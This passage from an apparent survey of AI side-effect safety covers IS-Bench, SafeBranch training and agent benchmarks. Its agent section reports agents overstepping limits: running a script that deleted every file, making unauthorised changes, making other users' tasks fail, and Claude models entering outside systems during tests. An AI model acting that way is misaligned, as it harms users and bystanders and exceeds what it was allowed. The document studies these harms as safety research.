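Collecting more demonstrations may not make up for gaps in them. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many, the results generally got worse for nearly every method. They suspect that the demonstrators' habits drifted between sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a designer needs consistent demonstrations as well as wide coverage. SafeQIL also produces no list of limits that a designer could check or correct.

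### A benchmark that scores the steps

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have probably been trained on many descriptions of household accidents. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models use this knowledge while carrying out an instruction. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. At each step, the model receives images of the scene and picks one of 18 skills, such as opening a door or placing one object on another.

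IS-Bench scores the route as well as the end state. If the robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt. IS-Bench therefore attaches each safety condition to a risky step. About a quarter of the conditions are precautions, which the robot must take before the risky step. The rest are follow-ups, such as turning off the stove after cooking.

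The table gives the results for GPT-4o under three kinds of prompt. The last two columns count only conditions whose risky step came up.

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken | Follow-ups done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder to consider hazards | 81% | 34% | 17% | 82% |
| Instruction to list the hazards first | 54% | 34% | 45% | 79% |
| The exact safety conditions | 76% | 68% | 94% | 90% |

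With only a general reminder, more than half of the completed tasks involved a violation. Asking GPT-4o to list the hazards first led it to take more precautions but finish far fewer tasks. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe completions from 43% to 53% and lowered its overall success by only four points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. GPT-4o improved most when it was told the hazards. It could evidently carry out most of the precautions but didn't notice that they were needed. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, and newer models may notice more.

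GPT-4o drafted the benchmark's safety principles from descriptions of the scenes, and people then checked and filtered them. The model was therefore useful for naming hazards beforehand, even though it missed most precautions while acting. But the filtering removed hazards that were very rare or hard to simulate, which are the ones a designer is most likely to overlook.

The range of test settings is also narrow. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that tests of physical agents are still mostly run in household simulators.

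### Going back to the step that caused the harm

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, train a vision-language model to take such precautions without a reminder. Their method builds its training examples from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model attempts a task in the simulator until one of the benchmark's safety conditions detects a violation, either before a risky action or at the end of the task.
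2. A second model, GPT-4o, identifies the step responsible and writes a short correction.
3. The simulator returns to the state before that step, and the first model chooses again with the correction in its input.
4. The method deletes the correction from the record, which leaves a safe and an unsafe action for the same situation.

In one example, the robot has to clean a running electric fan with a wet paper towel. Wiping the fan without first turning it off is unsafe. If the correction stayed in the record, the model might learn to turn the fan off only when someone told it to.

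Training then makes the safe action more likely relative to the unsafe one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. For the safe action, r⁺ is the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability before this stage of training, and r⁻ is the same for the unsafe action. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If r⁺ rises to 5 and r⁻ falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.31.

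RADT, which relabels hazards, also learns from matched successes and failures. It moves the forbidden boxes and keeps the actions the same, whereas SafeBranch changes the action in the same situation.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B on 475 pairs from 78 IS-Bench tasks. The table compares the original model with the trained one, and the last column gives the result of training the original model only to imitate safe behaviour.

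| Test | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Completed safely, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks left out of training | 66% → 59% | 3% → 28% | 22% |
| Tasks with an extra object in the scene | 90% → 82% | 5% → 36% | 35% |
| Tasks with a new target object | 80% → 69% | 5% → 47% | 43% |

On the 32 tasks, safe completions rose from one to nine. Imitation alone reached seven, so most of the gain probably came from imitating safe actions rather than comparing them with unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues also used these tasks to choose the final version of each model, so the two additional completions are weak evidence that the comparisons helped. The comparisons made more difference to individual safety conditions. With an extra object in the scene, the model trained on them met 59% of the conditions, compared with 39% after imitation alone.

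SafeBranch doesn't need a list of hazards when the robot is in use, but it does during training, because each violation has to be detected by a formal test that someone wrote, such as "the fan is off". Results on a second benchmark, SafetyALFRED, give some idea of how the model handles harms missing from its training examples. After training on pairs from that benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 3% to 43% on property damage and from 5% to 20% on misuse of appliances. The method couldn't produce any pairs for food spoilage or for falls and trips. Accuracy stayed at 8% on spoilage and rose only from 0% to 8% on falls and trips.

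In both benchmarks, the model acts like a manager, picking a skill such as "wipe" or "open" for the simulator to carry out. The results therefore don't cover what a worker might knock over while reaching for a plate.

### Language-model agents on computers

Language-model agents also receive an end state, such as a booked room or a running program, and choose the route themselves. But because they have learned from huge amounts of human writing, they can often recognise a harm that nobody listed. A worker trained to reduce its distance to a subgoal breaks the vase because nothing in its reward depends on the vase, whereas a language-model agent may point out the problem and go ahead anyway.

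Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. They designed 90 computer tasks to provoke it. In one, the user wants to use a script to tidy a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file. On average, nine models showed the tendency in 80.8% of tasks (63.3% for Claude Opus 4, 85.5% for GPT-5 and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1). The models fully carried out the undesired actions in 41.3% of tasks on average. Prompting Claude Opus 4 to reflect before each step cut its rate to 21.1%, though most models improved less.

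Rates are much lower on more ordinary office tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13.4% and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Many of these changes came from guessing what an ambiguous request meant. Excluding the ambiguous tasks lowers the share of successful runs with unauthorised changes from 12.8% to 4.1%.

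*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource another task was already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other one fail. Rates ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the average only to 38.2%. Agents that explicitly recognised the conflict still interfered in 68.5% of runs, so noticing the harm wasn't enough to prevent it. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents describes Claude models that entered real outside systems during tests.

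### Familiar harms and new kinds of harm

A few hard limits can cover many harms that nobody has named beforehand. A 20 kg robot has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s and 40 joules at 2 m/s. A speed limit therefore reduces the damage from a collision whether the robot hits a vase, a cat or something the designer never thought of. Xie and colleagues recommend similar measures for software, including restricted permissions, quotas and isolation. An agent without permission to stop other programs can't stop them, even if nobody has listed the programs that matter.

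Familiar hazards also recur often. Lee and colleagues count 321 safety conditions of seven types in IS-Bench. Three of those types (collisions and trips, food contamination, and fire) account for 229, or 71%. But the benchmark checks 244 of the 321 at the end of the task, and many of these concern things like an open door or a running tap, which a limit on the robot's speed wouldn't prevent.

Other researchers doubt that designers can name the damaging cases. Krakovna and colleagues developed their future-task bonus partly because designers can't foresee every side effect. Papadopoulos and Vouros add that experts often can't state the limits they follow. Researchers can't easily test how much harm a list misses, because they have to name a harm before they can count it. The nearest substitute is to hide a harm from the learner but count it in the score. SafeQIL's tests did this, and its agents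 still caused some of the hidden harm on every task. SafeBranch's training carried over well to new objects but hardly at all to types of harm missing from its training pairs.

These results support naming the familiar harms and enforcing limits on them. They also suggest that a worker trained on such a list will not learn to avoid other kinds of harm. A more direct test would be to train a model on six of IS-Bench's seven types of hazard, score it on the seventh, and repeat this for each type.

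Even that test would count hazards without measuring their severity. IS-Bench counts an open cabinet door and a stove left on as one condition each, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. The three most common types of hazard could therefore account for much more or much less than 71% of the damage in a real home.
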